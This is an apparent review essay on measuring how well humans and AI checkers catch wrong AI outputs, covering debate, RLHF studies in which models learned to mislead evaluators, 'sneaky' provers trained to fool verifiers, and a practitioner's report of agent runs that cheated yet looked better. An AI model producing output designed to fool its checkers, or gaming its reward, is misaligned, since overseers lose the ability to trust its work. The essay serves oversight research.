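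Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement (about 94% against 88%) and 25.9% faster (about 37 seconds against 49). Since they spent less time, extra time can't explain their higher accuracy. The assistant raised the accuracy they could reach in a given time, at least at this time budget. Unaided students might have caught up if they had an hour per case, and then the assistant's only benefit would be speed.

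The assistant's recommendations were about 93% accurate, so students who used it did only about one percentage point better than if they had copied it. They caught most of its mistakes, which means they must also have overruled a fair number of its correct recommendations.

Most cases met most requirements, so raw accuracy is a poor measure of how well students caught violations. On the requirement that the plaintiff not request more than the original complaint did, raw accuracy rose only from 90% to 91% with the assistant, but students with it caught 17 of 18 violations and students without it caught 11. Balanced accuracy rose from about 77% to 93%. On the requirement to document the debtor's address, raw accuracy rose by seven points with the assistant, although students caught 12 of 19 violations with it and 13 without it.

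In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who check the work of an AI agent that browses the web and leaves a long record of its steps and screenshots. The researchers designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and links each to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display, spending around four minutes on each. Half of the answers were wrong.

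With the new display, participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds before. They also reported more confidence. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages for each kind of verdict imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so both extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers.

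The new display seems to shorten checking time without raising the highest accuracy checkers can reach, although the study had so few wrong answers that it could easily have missed a moderate change in detection. Its clearest effect was to make participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence in those cases was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. This was the only effect in the study whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and it did so narrowly.

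The legal assistant had no part in writing the filings and pointed students to passages they could read for themselves. In the agent study, the new display's marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent falsely believed it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. I suspect this difference in the help explains much of the gap in results, but the studies also differed in tasks, participants and size.

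### Arguments as a form of help

A single source of help may repeat the producer's mistakes. One remedy is debate, in which two advisers defend different answers to the checker and can point out flaws in each other's case. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provided the first evidence that debate works on a realistic task. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a short story they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read it each argued for one answer and could quote short passages. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

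Judges reached 84% accuracy after an average of 2.7 rounds of debate, and 74% after 4.0 rounds of consultancy. When GPT-4 argued, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, which was not a significant difference. The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported better results for debates between language models.

The 2023 experiment gives only two points per curve, one at the start, when judges were close to 50% accuracy, and one when they chose to stop. Sorting the sessions by length would not supply the missing points, since judges probably kept going longer on harder questions. There are signs that the debate judges stopped before reaching the highest accuracy they could. Michael and colleagues estimated that flaws in the questions would limit even a very good judge to about 92.5%. In a quarter of the debates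 that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

Those judges had no prior opinion about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject people already have opinions about, COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims, such as that homemade masks filter worse than surgical ones. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again. A session took about 11 minutes.

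| Judges and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical judges, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate also moved both groups' confidence towards the truth. Consultancy moved the mainstream judges' confidence away from it and had no significant effect on the sceptics'. The final Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy.

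Each of these curves again has two points. The study doesn't show how much judges would have gained from spending the 11 minutes alone with the sources, so some of the improvement after debate may come from time and evidence rather than from the opposing arguments. It also doesn't compare debate with open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which side to argue.

### Why a curve can fall

Giving checkers more resources can make them less accurate, because they don't always know which help to ignore. If they did, more help would never make them less accurate.

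Extra checks can reduce accuracy when each one adds a chance of rejecting good work. Suppose a single check passes 95% of correct outputs and catches 30% of wrong ones, and a company runs several independent checks on each output and rejects it if it fails any of them. Balanced accuracy is 62.5% with one check and peaks at about 81% with six. With 16 checks, the company catches nearly every wrong output but passes only 44% of the correct ones, and balanced accuracy falls to 72%. Nie and colleagues tried this rule with 16 votes. On two of their three sets of proofs, it rejected more than 10% of the correct ones with every model they used as a checker.

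*Sherlock*, a study of AI agents' workflows, found that redundant checks sometimes lowered accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it may appear that accuracy falls as a checker gets more resources. The study compared different kinds of verifier that use different amounts of resources, such as a model that critiques its own work and a debate between several models. It did not test one checker with steadily increasing resources.

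Persuasive help lowers accuracy in another way, as the consultancy sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study show. If we treat the consultant's position as the output to check, we can calculate a pass rate and a detection rate from the paper's counts. Before the conversation, judges agreed with 62% of the consultants who would argue for the truth and disagreed with 61% of those who would argue for a falsehood. Afterwards, they accepted 84% of the true positions but rejected only 37% of the false ones. Judges had become more willing to believe the consultant whether or not it was right, and the fall in the detection rate slightly outweighed the rise in the pass rate. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge ended up with the wrong one about half the time.

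An adviser who argues more skilfully for a wrong answer can make checking less accurate. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 was less persuasive than human consultants when arguing for the wrong answer. Judges rejected that answer in 87% of sessions with GPT-4 and 60% of sessions with human consultants.

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same verifier can also lower accuracy, because the calls tend to make the same mistakes. If a single call has a 40% chance of rejecting a certain wrong proof, the majority verdict of 15 calls has only a 21% chance, because adding votes makes the model's usual answer more likely to win. Voting improves detection of the wrong outputs that the model usually rejects and worsens detection of those it usually accepts, so the overall detection rate falls if the model usually accepts enough of the wrong outputs.

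Even when accuracy doesn't fall with repeated checking, it may improve very little. An earlier version of a 2026 paper on the Manin constant, a long-standing problem in number theory, contained a mistake that human readers had missed and that two frontier AI systems had missed in 12 rounds of review. Another round of the same kind of review would probably not have caught it, but Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify did.

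## Why the score depends on who produced the output

An accuracy curve is measured with one fixed producer, but AI companies often change their producers. After a company measures how well its reviewers check one research agent's analyses, it may replace the agent with a more capable one or train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts. Either change can make the measured accuracy wrong, even if the reviewers, the task and the hour they get stay the same.

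A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones tend to be harder to see. Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, whether or not the agent gets better at the work. If reviewers never look at file names in the appendix, an analysis spoiled by a file named scheming_test.py earns as much approval as a sound one, and training does not discourage the agent from choosing such a name again.

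### Stronger producers leave subtler mistakes

*Variation in Verification* varied the difficulty of the problem, the producer's ability to solve such problems, and the checker's ability to solve them. It used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about text. Checkers wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict without seeing the reference answer.

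Strong producers fail mostly on hard problems, so comparing producers on all their wrong solutions would also compare problems of different difficulty. The researchers therefore measured detection only on problems that every producer had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution from each producer per problem. On the mathematics problems, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If it had accepted every right solution from both producers, its balanced accuracy would have been 84% on Llama-3.1-8B and less than 59% on Qwen3-32B.

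Detection fell this way in all three domains and for nearly all the checkers. Harder problems made checkers more likely to reject right solutions but didn't consistently change how many wrong ones they caught. One possible reason for the rejections is that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a right answer when their own is wrong.

Better problem solvers were usually better checkers, but a better checker didn't always help. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter checker was also smaller when the producer was strong. A company that measured a checker's value on a weak producer's output would therefore tend to overestimate its value on a strong producer's output.

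Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the fall, because they lower the measured detection rate more when the producer is strong. The researchers added a grading step to reduce the number of right answers marked wrong, but it can't correct errors in the benchmark's own answers.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used experts rather than final answers to judge solutions. They took 80 recent mathematics olympiad problems and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake or lacked proper support.

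The researchers then tested 29 models as checkers. The three producers also checked their own work and each other's. The table shows the share of wrong steps that each one caught.

| Checker | Wrong steps by Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrong steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong steps by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8% | 24.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 74.6% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 | 80.5% | 74.0% | 79.4% |

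Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three models at solving the problems, with four fully correct solutions out of 72. As a checker, it caught most of its own wrong steps but only a quarter of the stronger models' wrong steps. Its balanced accuracy was about 79% on its own steps and 62% on each of the other models' steps, so its overall score of 70.6% doesn't match its performance on any of the three producers.

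GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught most of the wrong steps no matter who wrote them, so how subtle a mistake is depends on the checker. A supervisor weaker than the system it supervises is in the same position as Claude Sonnet 4, and testing it on outputs from equally capable models would overstate how well it can check that system's outputs.

A weaker checker, with 36 billion parameters, missed one of the mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. The annotators noticed that equality at a single point doesn't make two polynomials identical, but the checker accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

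The size of the drop from 62% to 25% is uncertain. Every step that follows from a mistake also counts as wrong, so one obvious mistake early in a long solution can make many later steps easy to flag. Claude Sonnet 4's solutions had the most steps. *Hard2Verify* comes from the same company as *Variation in Verification* and shares two of its authors, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. But its labels don't depend on a benchmark's final answers, so mistakes in the answer key are a less likely explanation for the pattern.

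### Training on approval keeps the mistakes that checkers miss

Selection by an imperfect checker can lower the detection rate even if the producer learns nothing new. Suppose a company keeps the outputs that a checker accepts and trains the producer to reproduce that mix. Let $a$ be the probability that the checker accepts a particular wrong output. It is high for some wrong outputs and low for others, and its average is $1-d$, where $d$ is the detection rate. Wrong outputs with a high $a$ are more likely to survive the selection, so the detection rate on the next set of wrong outputs is

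$$d'=d-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{1-d}.$$

A variance can't be negative, so this kind of selection never raises the detection rate. It lowers the rate unless the checker is equally likely to accept every wrong output.

In a made-up example, half of a producer's outputs are right, and the checker accepts 90% of those. Four-fifths of the wrong outputs contain an obvious mistake, which the checker catches 90% of the time. The rest contain a subtle mistake, which the checker catches 10% of the time.

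| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are right | 50% | 78% | 83% |
| Outputs that the checker accepts | 58% | 84% | 89% |
| Detection rate | 74% | 35% | 14% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82% | 62% | 52% |

The training improves the work here by removing most of the obvious mistakes. But the checker accepts subtle mistakes as often as right outputs, so further rounds would leave the share of right outputs at about 83%. By then the checker is hardly better than chance at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Real training can also produce new outputs instead of just changing how often the old ones appear, so it may do better than this or produce mistakes that are new to the checker.

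*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affects human checkers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to get high scores from it. The study applied RLHF to two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs.

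They trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, built from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The other used a general reward model, built from users' preferences between pairs of chatbot answers on the website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

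Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluation error after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
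| Detection rate before training | 59.0% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Detection rate after training | 34.9% | 29.8% | 52.1% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The detection rates also overstate how often evaluators recognized wrong outputs, because answering "unsure" about a wrong output counted as rejecting it.

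After training, the model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments, and its wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the faults that people look for first. Harder questions can't explain the fall in detection, because Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

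Greater ability is also an unlikely explanation, since the models had hardly improved at the tasks. The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. These models did become more accurate, and people's tendency to accept wrong outputs rose much less. The imperfect rewards therefore seem to have caused most of the increase.

The programming result is less surprising than the question-answering result. Rewarding a model for passing two simple tests does little to make the rest of the program correct, and the evaluators relied on similar tests. The question-answering result is more worrying because the general reward came from ordinary chatbot users who weren't rating answers to these questions, yet training on it still cut detection by more than 23 points.

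Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so the study can't show whether an hour with each passage would have prevented the fall. Evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and they missed more than 40% of the wrong answers even before training. The models are also small and old by current standards. The study is good evidence that training on an imperfect reward can make outputs harder to check, but its numbers shouldn't be applied to today's systems.

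The same study found that an automated checker's score could also fail to carry over from one model to another. The checker was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, used here to detect wrong outputs. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. A developer who had tested the probe only on the deliberately flawed model would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the RLHF models.

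### Training can also make outputs easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to solve grade-school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the solutions the model had written before training.

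This model's reward came from an answer key, so training didn't reward it for persuading anyone. Its solutions still became hard to check because nothing rewarded it for keeping them readable. Training against an answer key therefore avoids rewarding persuasive mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that people can check the solutions.

The researchers then added a much smaller model as a verifier and trained in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model, called the prover, was then rewarded for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier learned from examples of both.

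Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they found its solutions about as easy to check as those from before training. However, it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. The paper calls this loss a "legibility tax" but acknowledges that a separate model might be able to avoid it by rewriting solutions clearly.

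Contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. This evidence is much weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors, while the main experiment had 75 and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. Contractors in the pilot saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the paper warns that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the fall, but learning can't easily explain it because learning would normally have raised accuracy.

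If the pilot result is right, one model played two roles on the same kind of problem, and training made people more accurate at checking its work in one role and less accurate in the other. How well people can check grade-school mathematics in under a minute would then depend on whether the producer is trying to help them.

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions, which together cover both kinds of producer. Completeness requires the helpful prover to give correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any prover in the same class of models, including one that is trying to fool it. An average over a particular producer's outputs is weak evidence of soundness, because that producer may rarely make the mistakes that the verifier would miss.

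Because no experiment can try every prover in a class, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against each verifier and counted the training steps the provers needed to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool, and so did larger ones. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all the attacks within a limit of 8,000 steps. The paper says the attacks were far from complete, so this result shows only that those provers failed within that limit.

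### Long tasks without an answer key

These experiments used short problems with known answers. For longer work, such as a research project an agent runs for days, most of the evidence comes from people who use the systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks AI systems' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it, especially where the work is hard to check.

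This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. It comes mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very difficult tasks that the systems did with little human involvement. He expects the problems to be much less common in ordinary coding with a person closely involved.

Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's assessment of quality could be a surprisingly poor guide to actual progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. In his experience, AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. He suspects the main cause is training that rewards the wrong things on tasks that are hard to grade. That would be the effect Wen and colleagues measured, on a larger scale. But his experience isn't enough to separate this effect from that of greater ability, because more capable systems would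 also leave subtler mistakes.

His observation is specific to current systems. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour he described would become much less common within a year on tasks similarly difficult for the systems of the time. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and automated checks don't help.

### Reporting accuracy by producer

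Experimenters should report a checkability score together with who produced the output and whether that producer was trained on the checker's verdicts, or on a reward that imitates them. They should measure again when the producer changes. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 verifiers for robot policies, the models that choose a robot's actions. It identifies three ways of validating a verifier: comparing its scores with human labels, measuring how well a policy trained on it performs, and testing how it behaves when a policy exploits its mistakes. Comparing scores with labels on a fixed set of outputs can't show how well the verifier will work once training changes the outputs.

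A useful measure for this purpose is verifier error over training. The experimenter saves the producer at several points during training and has each saved version attempt the same tasks. The answer key should be one that played no part in the training. For the version $P_k$ saved at point $k$, the main error is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts:

$$e_k=\Pr[\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong},P_k].$$

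The experimenter should also record the share of right outputs that the checker rejects, since a checker could make $e_k$ zero by rejecting everything. In the task-specific case, Wen and colleagues report two points on this curve, 41.0% before training and 65.1% after. More points would show when the rise began and might help a developer decide when to stop training. If approval keeps rising while correctness stays flat, further training is only making the outputs look better.

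Using the same tasks throughout separates changes in the producer from changes in difficulty. But Greenblatt argues that a fixed set can miss the problem, because misbehaviour is most common near the limit of what a system can do, and that limit moves. A company would therefore need a second set of tasks that it updates to stay difficult for each new producer.

The average should have a worst-case figure beside it. For a stated set of producers $\mathcal P$, that figure is

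$$A_{\text{worst}}=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}A(T,P,C,R).$$

On *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 had a balanced accuracy of 70.6% overall as a checker, but only about 62% on the producer it checked worst of the three. GPT-5 scored 86.5% overall and about 83% at worst. Claude Sonnet 4 looks like a fairly useful checker from its overall score, but its worst result shows that it would let through most of the wrong steps from a stronger model.

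The worst case is meaningful only if the set of producers is limited, because for any checker that sometimes accepts wrong outputs, one can imagine a producer whose wrong outputs are all accepted. Soundness avoids this problem by considering only provers from the same class of models as the helpful prover. Even within that class, testing may underestimate the worst case, since an untested producer might produce a worse result.

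Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on how the company uses the checker. If people check outputs from a stable producer that never learns from their verdicts, the average on that producer's outputs is a reasonable guide. If the checker's verdicts are the training reward, training pushes the producer toward outputs that the checker wrongly accepts, so the worst case deserves more weight.

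Measuring all this takes many hours of labelling. The labels for *Hard2Verify* took at least two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, labelling 200 solutions from each of five saved versions of a producer would take at least 2,500 hours. The amount of labelling also grows as the producer improves. If 95% of its outputs are right, finding 100 wrong ones in a random sample means labelling about 2,000 outputs.

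## What agreement among judges can reveal without an answer key

An answer key can take thousands of hours of expert work, and for some outputs no expert could write one. Measuring agreement takes much less work. The company from the earlier example could give 100 of its research agent's analyses to each of three reviewers. Each reviewer works alone, with an hour per analysis and their own AI critic, and accepts or rejects every analysis. The critics have to be separate because reviewers who read the same critique would probably repeat its mistakes, and their verdicts would then match whether or not the analyses were sound.

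The company has 300 verdicts and doesn't know which are right. It can still learn something from which ones agree, but how much depends on what it is willing to assume about the reviewers' mistakes.

### Counting matching verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose that reviewers A and B give these verdicts on the 100 analyses:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
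|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 68 | 22 | 90 |
| A rejects | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 68 + 8 = 76 of the 100 analyses, so raw agreement is 76%. With three or more judges, raw agreement is usually the average over all pairs of judges.

The 76% sounds better than it is, because both reviewers accept most of what they see. If A had accepted 90 analyses at random and B had accepted 70 at random, they would have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

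$$\kappa=\frac{0.76-0.66}{1-0.66}\approx0.29.$$

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but calculates chance agreement from the pooled verdicts. The two reviewers together accepted 160 times out of 200, or 80%, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Ignoring a small correction for sample size, alpha is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. It is lower than kappa because it counts A's greater leniency as disagreement, while kappa takes each judge's acceptance rate as given. Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. For comparison, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.72 between two experts who judged whether AI answers about the news were neutral.

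Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, doesn't measure accuracy because it also depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs. Suppose two judges make independent errors, and each correctly judges 90% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones. They agree 82% of the time whatever the mix, but their kappa is 0.64 if half of the outputs are right and only 0.25 if 95% are. A company that replaced its agent with a better one could therefore see kappa fall sharply even though its reviewers checked as well as before. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give this dependence on the mix as a reason to estimate judges' error rates directly where possible.

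Passonneau and Carpenter conclude in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct labels. They point out that two judges who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions agree perfectly, even after correction for chance.

### From agreement to accuracy

With some assumptions, agreement rates do reveal accuracy. Suppose that judge 1 is right with probability $p_1$ and judge 2 with probability $p_2$, that each is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, and that their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If we rescale accuracy as $c=2p-1$, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfection, the agreement rate is

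$$a_{12}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)=\frac{1+c_1c_2}{2}.$$

One pair of judges gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. A third judge brings the total to three equations and three unknowns, and they have a simple solution:

$$c_1^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

For example, suppose reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the analyses, reviewers 1 and 3 on 66%, and reviewers 2 and 3 on 62%. Then $c_1^2$ = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so $c_1$ is 0.8 and reviewer 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for reviewer 2 and 70% for reviewer 3. But $c_1$ could also be −0.8, which would make the reviewers 10%, 20% and 30% accurate, because flipping every verdict leaves the agreement rates unchanged. The company therefore has to assume that its reviewers are mostly better than chance, or have someone establish the correct verdicts on a few analyses.

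Dawid and Skene (1979) solved a more general version of this problem for medical records. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, they showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. In one example, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each judge's error rates as if the guess were correct, uses those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

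The resulting estimates can contradict a majority vote. In an example adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter, only 20% of outputs are right. One judge accepts 75% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, a second accepts 65% and 30%, and a third accepts 90% and 20%. If the first two accept an output and the third rejects it, the probability that it is right is only 11%, because right outputs are rare and the third judge is the most accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on crowd workers' labels for the meanings of 45 words. It assigned most labels with high confidence, even for words where agreement among trained annotators had been low, but that confidence is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

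Dawid and Skene's model lets a judge's accuracy differ between right and wrong outputs. Walter and Irwig explain why the model then needs at least three judges. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of outputs that are right.

Their worked example shows why separate error rates matter. Three radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. By the model's estimates, they wrongly reported it in 1% to 3.5% of healthy men and missed 24%, 36% and 25% of real cases. The simple agreement formula puts the first radiologist's accuracy at 98%. That is about right overall, but only about 5% of the men had the condition, so missing nearly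 a quarter of the cases barely lowered his score. The small number of cases also makes the estimated miss rates imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, criticize an earlier published solution that relied on agreement rates alone for ignoring this difference between right and wrong outputs. If all three judges find wrong outputs harder, their mistakes will cluster on those outputs, even if the errors are independent within each kind. Covariances avoid the problem. Take the share of outputs that judges $i$ and $j$ both accept, and subtract the share they would both accept by chance, given how often each accepts. If errors are independent within each kind of output, the difference is

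$$q(1-q)(2A_i-1)(2A_j-1),$$

where $q$ is the share of outputs that are right and $A_i$ is judge $i$'s balanced accuracy. The factor $q(1-q)$ is the same for every pair, so the company can rank its reviewers by balanced accuracy without knowing $q$. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) develops this approach for any number of judges.

### When the same flaw misleads every judge

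These methods all assume that judges err independently of one another, both on outputs that are right and on outputs that are wrong. If three independent judges are each 80% accurate, any two agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of outputs, and the formula correctly recovers the 80% from that agreement rate.

Now suppose that a file name like scheming_test.py spoils a fifth of the analyses, and all three reviewers accept those analyses without noticing the problem. On the rest, they are still 80% accurate with independent errors. Each pair now agrees on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 74.4% of the analyses, because a shared mistake counts as agreement. The accuracy estimated from the formula rises from 80% to about 85%, while the true accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

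The same verdicts could also occur if that fifth of the analyses is plainly sound and all three reviewers are right to accept it.

| | Independent errors | All wrong on a fifth | All right on a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between each pair | 68% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 64% | 84% |

In the last two columns, the reviewers accept and reject in the same pattern, and only the truth about the fifth differs, so no statistic calculated from the verdicts alone can distinguish these cases.

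Sometimes the verdicts do show that the independence assumption has failed. If judge 1 agrees with each of the others 90% of the time and those two agree with each other 80% of the time, the formula gives judge 1 an accuracy of 102%. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues count such impossible results as an advantage of exact solutions because they reveal the failure. But for the reviewers who missed the file name, the formula returns a plausible 85%. A fourth reviewer would give the company a chance of noticing. Four independent reviewers with 85% accuracy would split two against two on about 10% of the analyses, while these four would do so on about 12%. Even then, the company would learn only that the model doesn't fit, because the excess of even splits is the same whether the true accuracy is 64% or 84%.

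AI judges often make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be less than one.

### What disagreement can prove

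Disagreement gives only an upper limit on the judges' average accuracy, but that limit holds even if their errors are correlated. If two judges give different verdicts on 20 of 100 yes-or-no items, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the 20. They have made at least 20 errors between them, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds alarms on this kind of reasoning and presents them as a partial answer to the question of who judges the judges. Someone who uses AI judges sets a minimum standard for them, and the alarm goes off if their verdicts mean they can't all have met it. The user doesn't have to understand the outputs being judged, which would be useful to a supervisor whose judges know more than the supervisor does.

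The alarm works by trying out every possible answer key, or rather every possible count of right answers. Suppose there are $n$ outputs, of which an unknown number $g$ are right, and judge $i$ accepts $N_i$ of them. Let $x_i$ be the number of right outputs the judge accepts and $y_i$ the number of wrong outputs the judge rejects. These numbers must satisfy

$$N_i=x_i+(n-g-y_i),\qquad 0\le x_i\le g,\qquad 0\le y_i\le n-g.$$

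The equation splits the accepted outputs into right ones and wrong ones that the judge missed. A test with ten outputs allows 286 combinations of $g$, $x_i$ and $y_i$, but only 35 satisfy the equation if the judge accepted four.

For each value of $g$ from 0 to $n$, a computer searches for whole numbers that satisfy the constraints and put every judge above the standard, such as accepting more than half of the right outputs and rejecting more than half of the wrong ones. This search under linear equations and inequalities is a linear programming problem. If the search fails for every $g$, at least one judge is below the standard.

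Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues had tried this in 2024 with three language models that graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as wrong, so it could have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers as right, so it could have accepted more than half of the right ones only if there were at most 93. Those limits add up to 146, which is fewer than the 281 answers, so the two models couldn't both have met the standard. The answer key shows that neither did. Mistral Large caught 11% of the wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 48% of the right ones.

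The third grader, Claude Haiku, did meet the standard. When it was paired with Mistral Large, the alarm did not go off, even though Mistral Large missed almost nine in ten wrong answers. The alarm also can't identify which judge is at fault, since the answer may change with the value of $g$.

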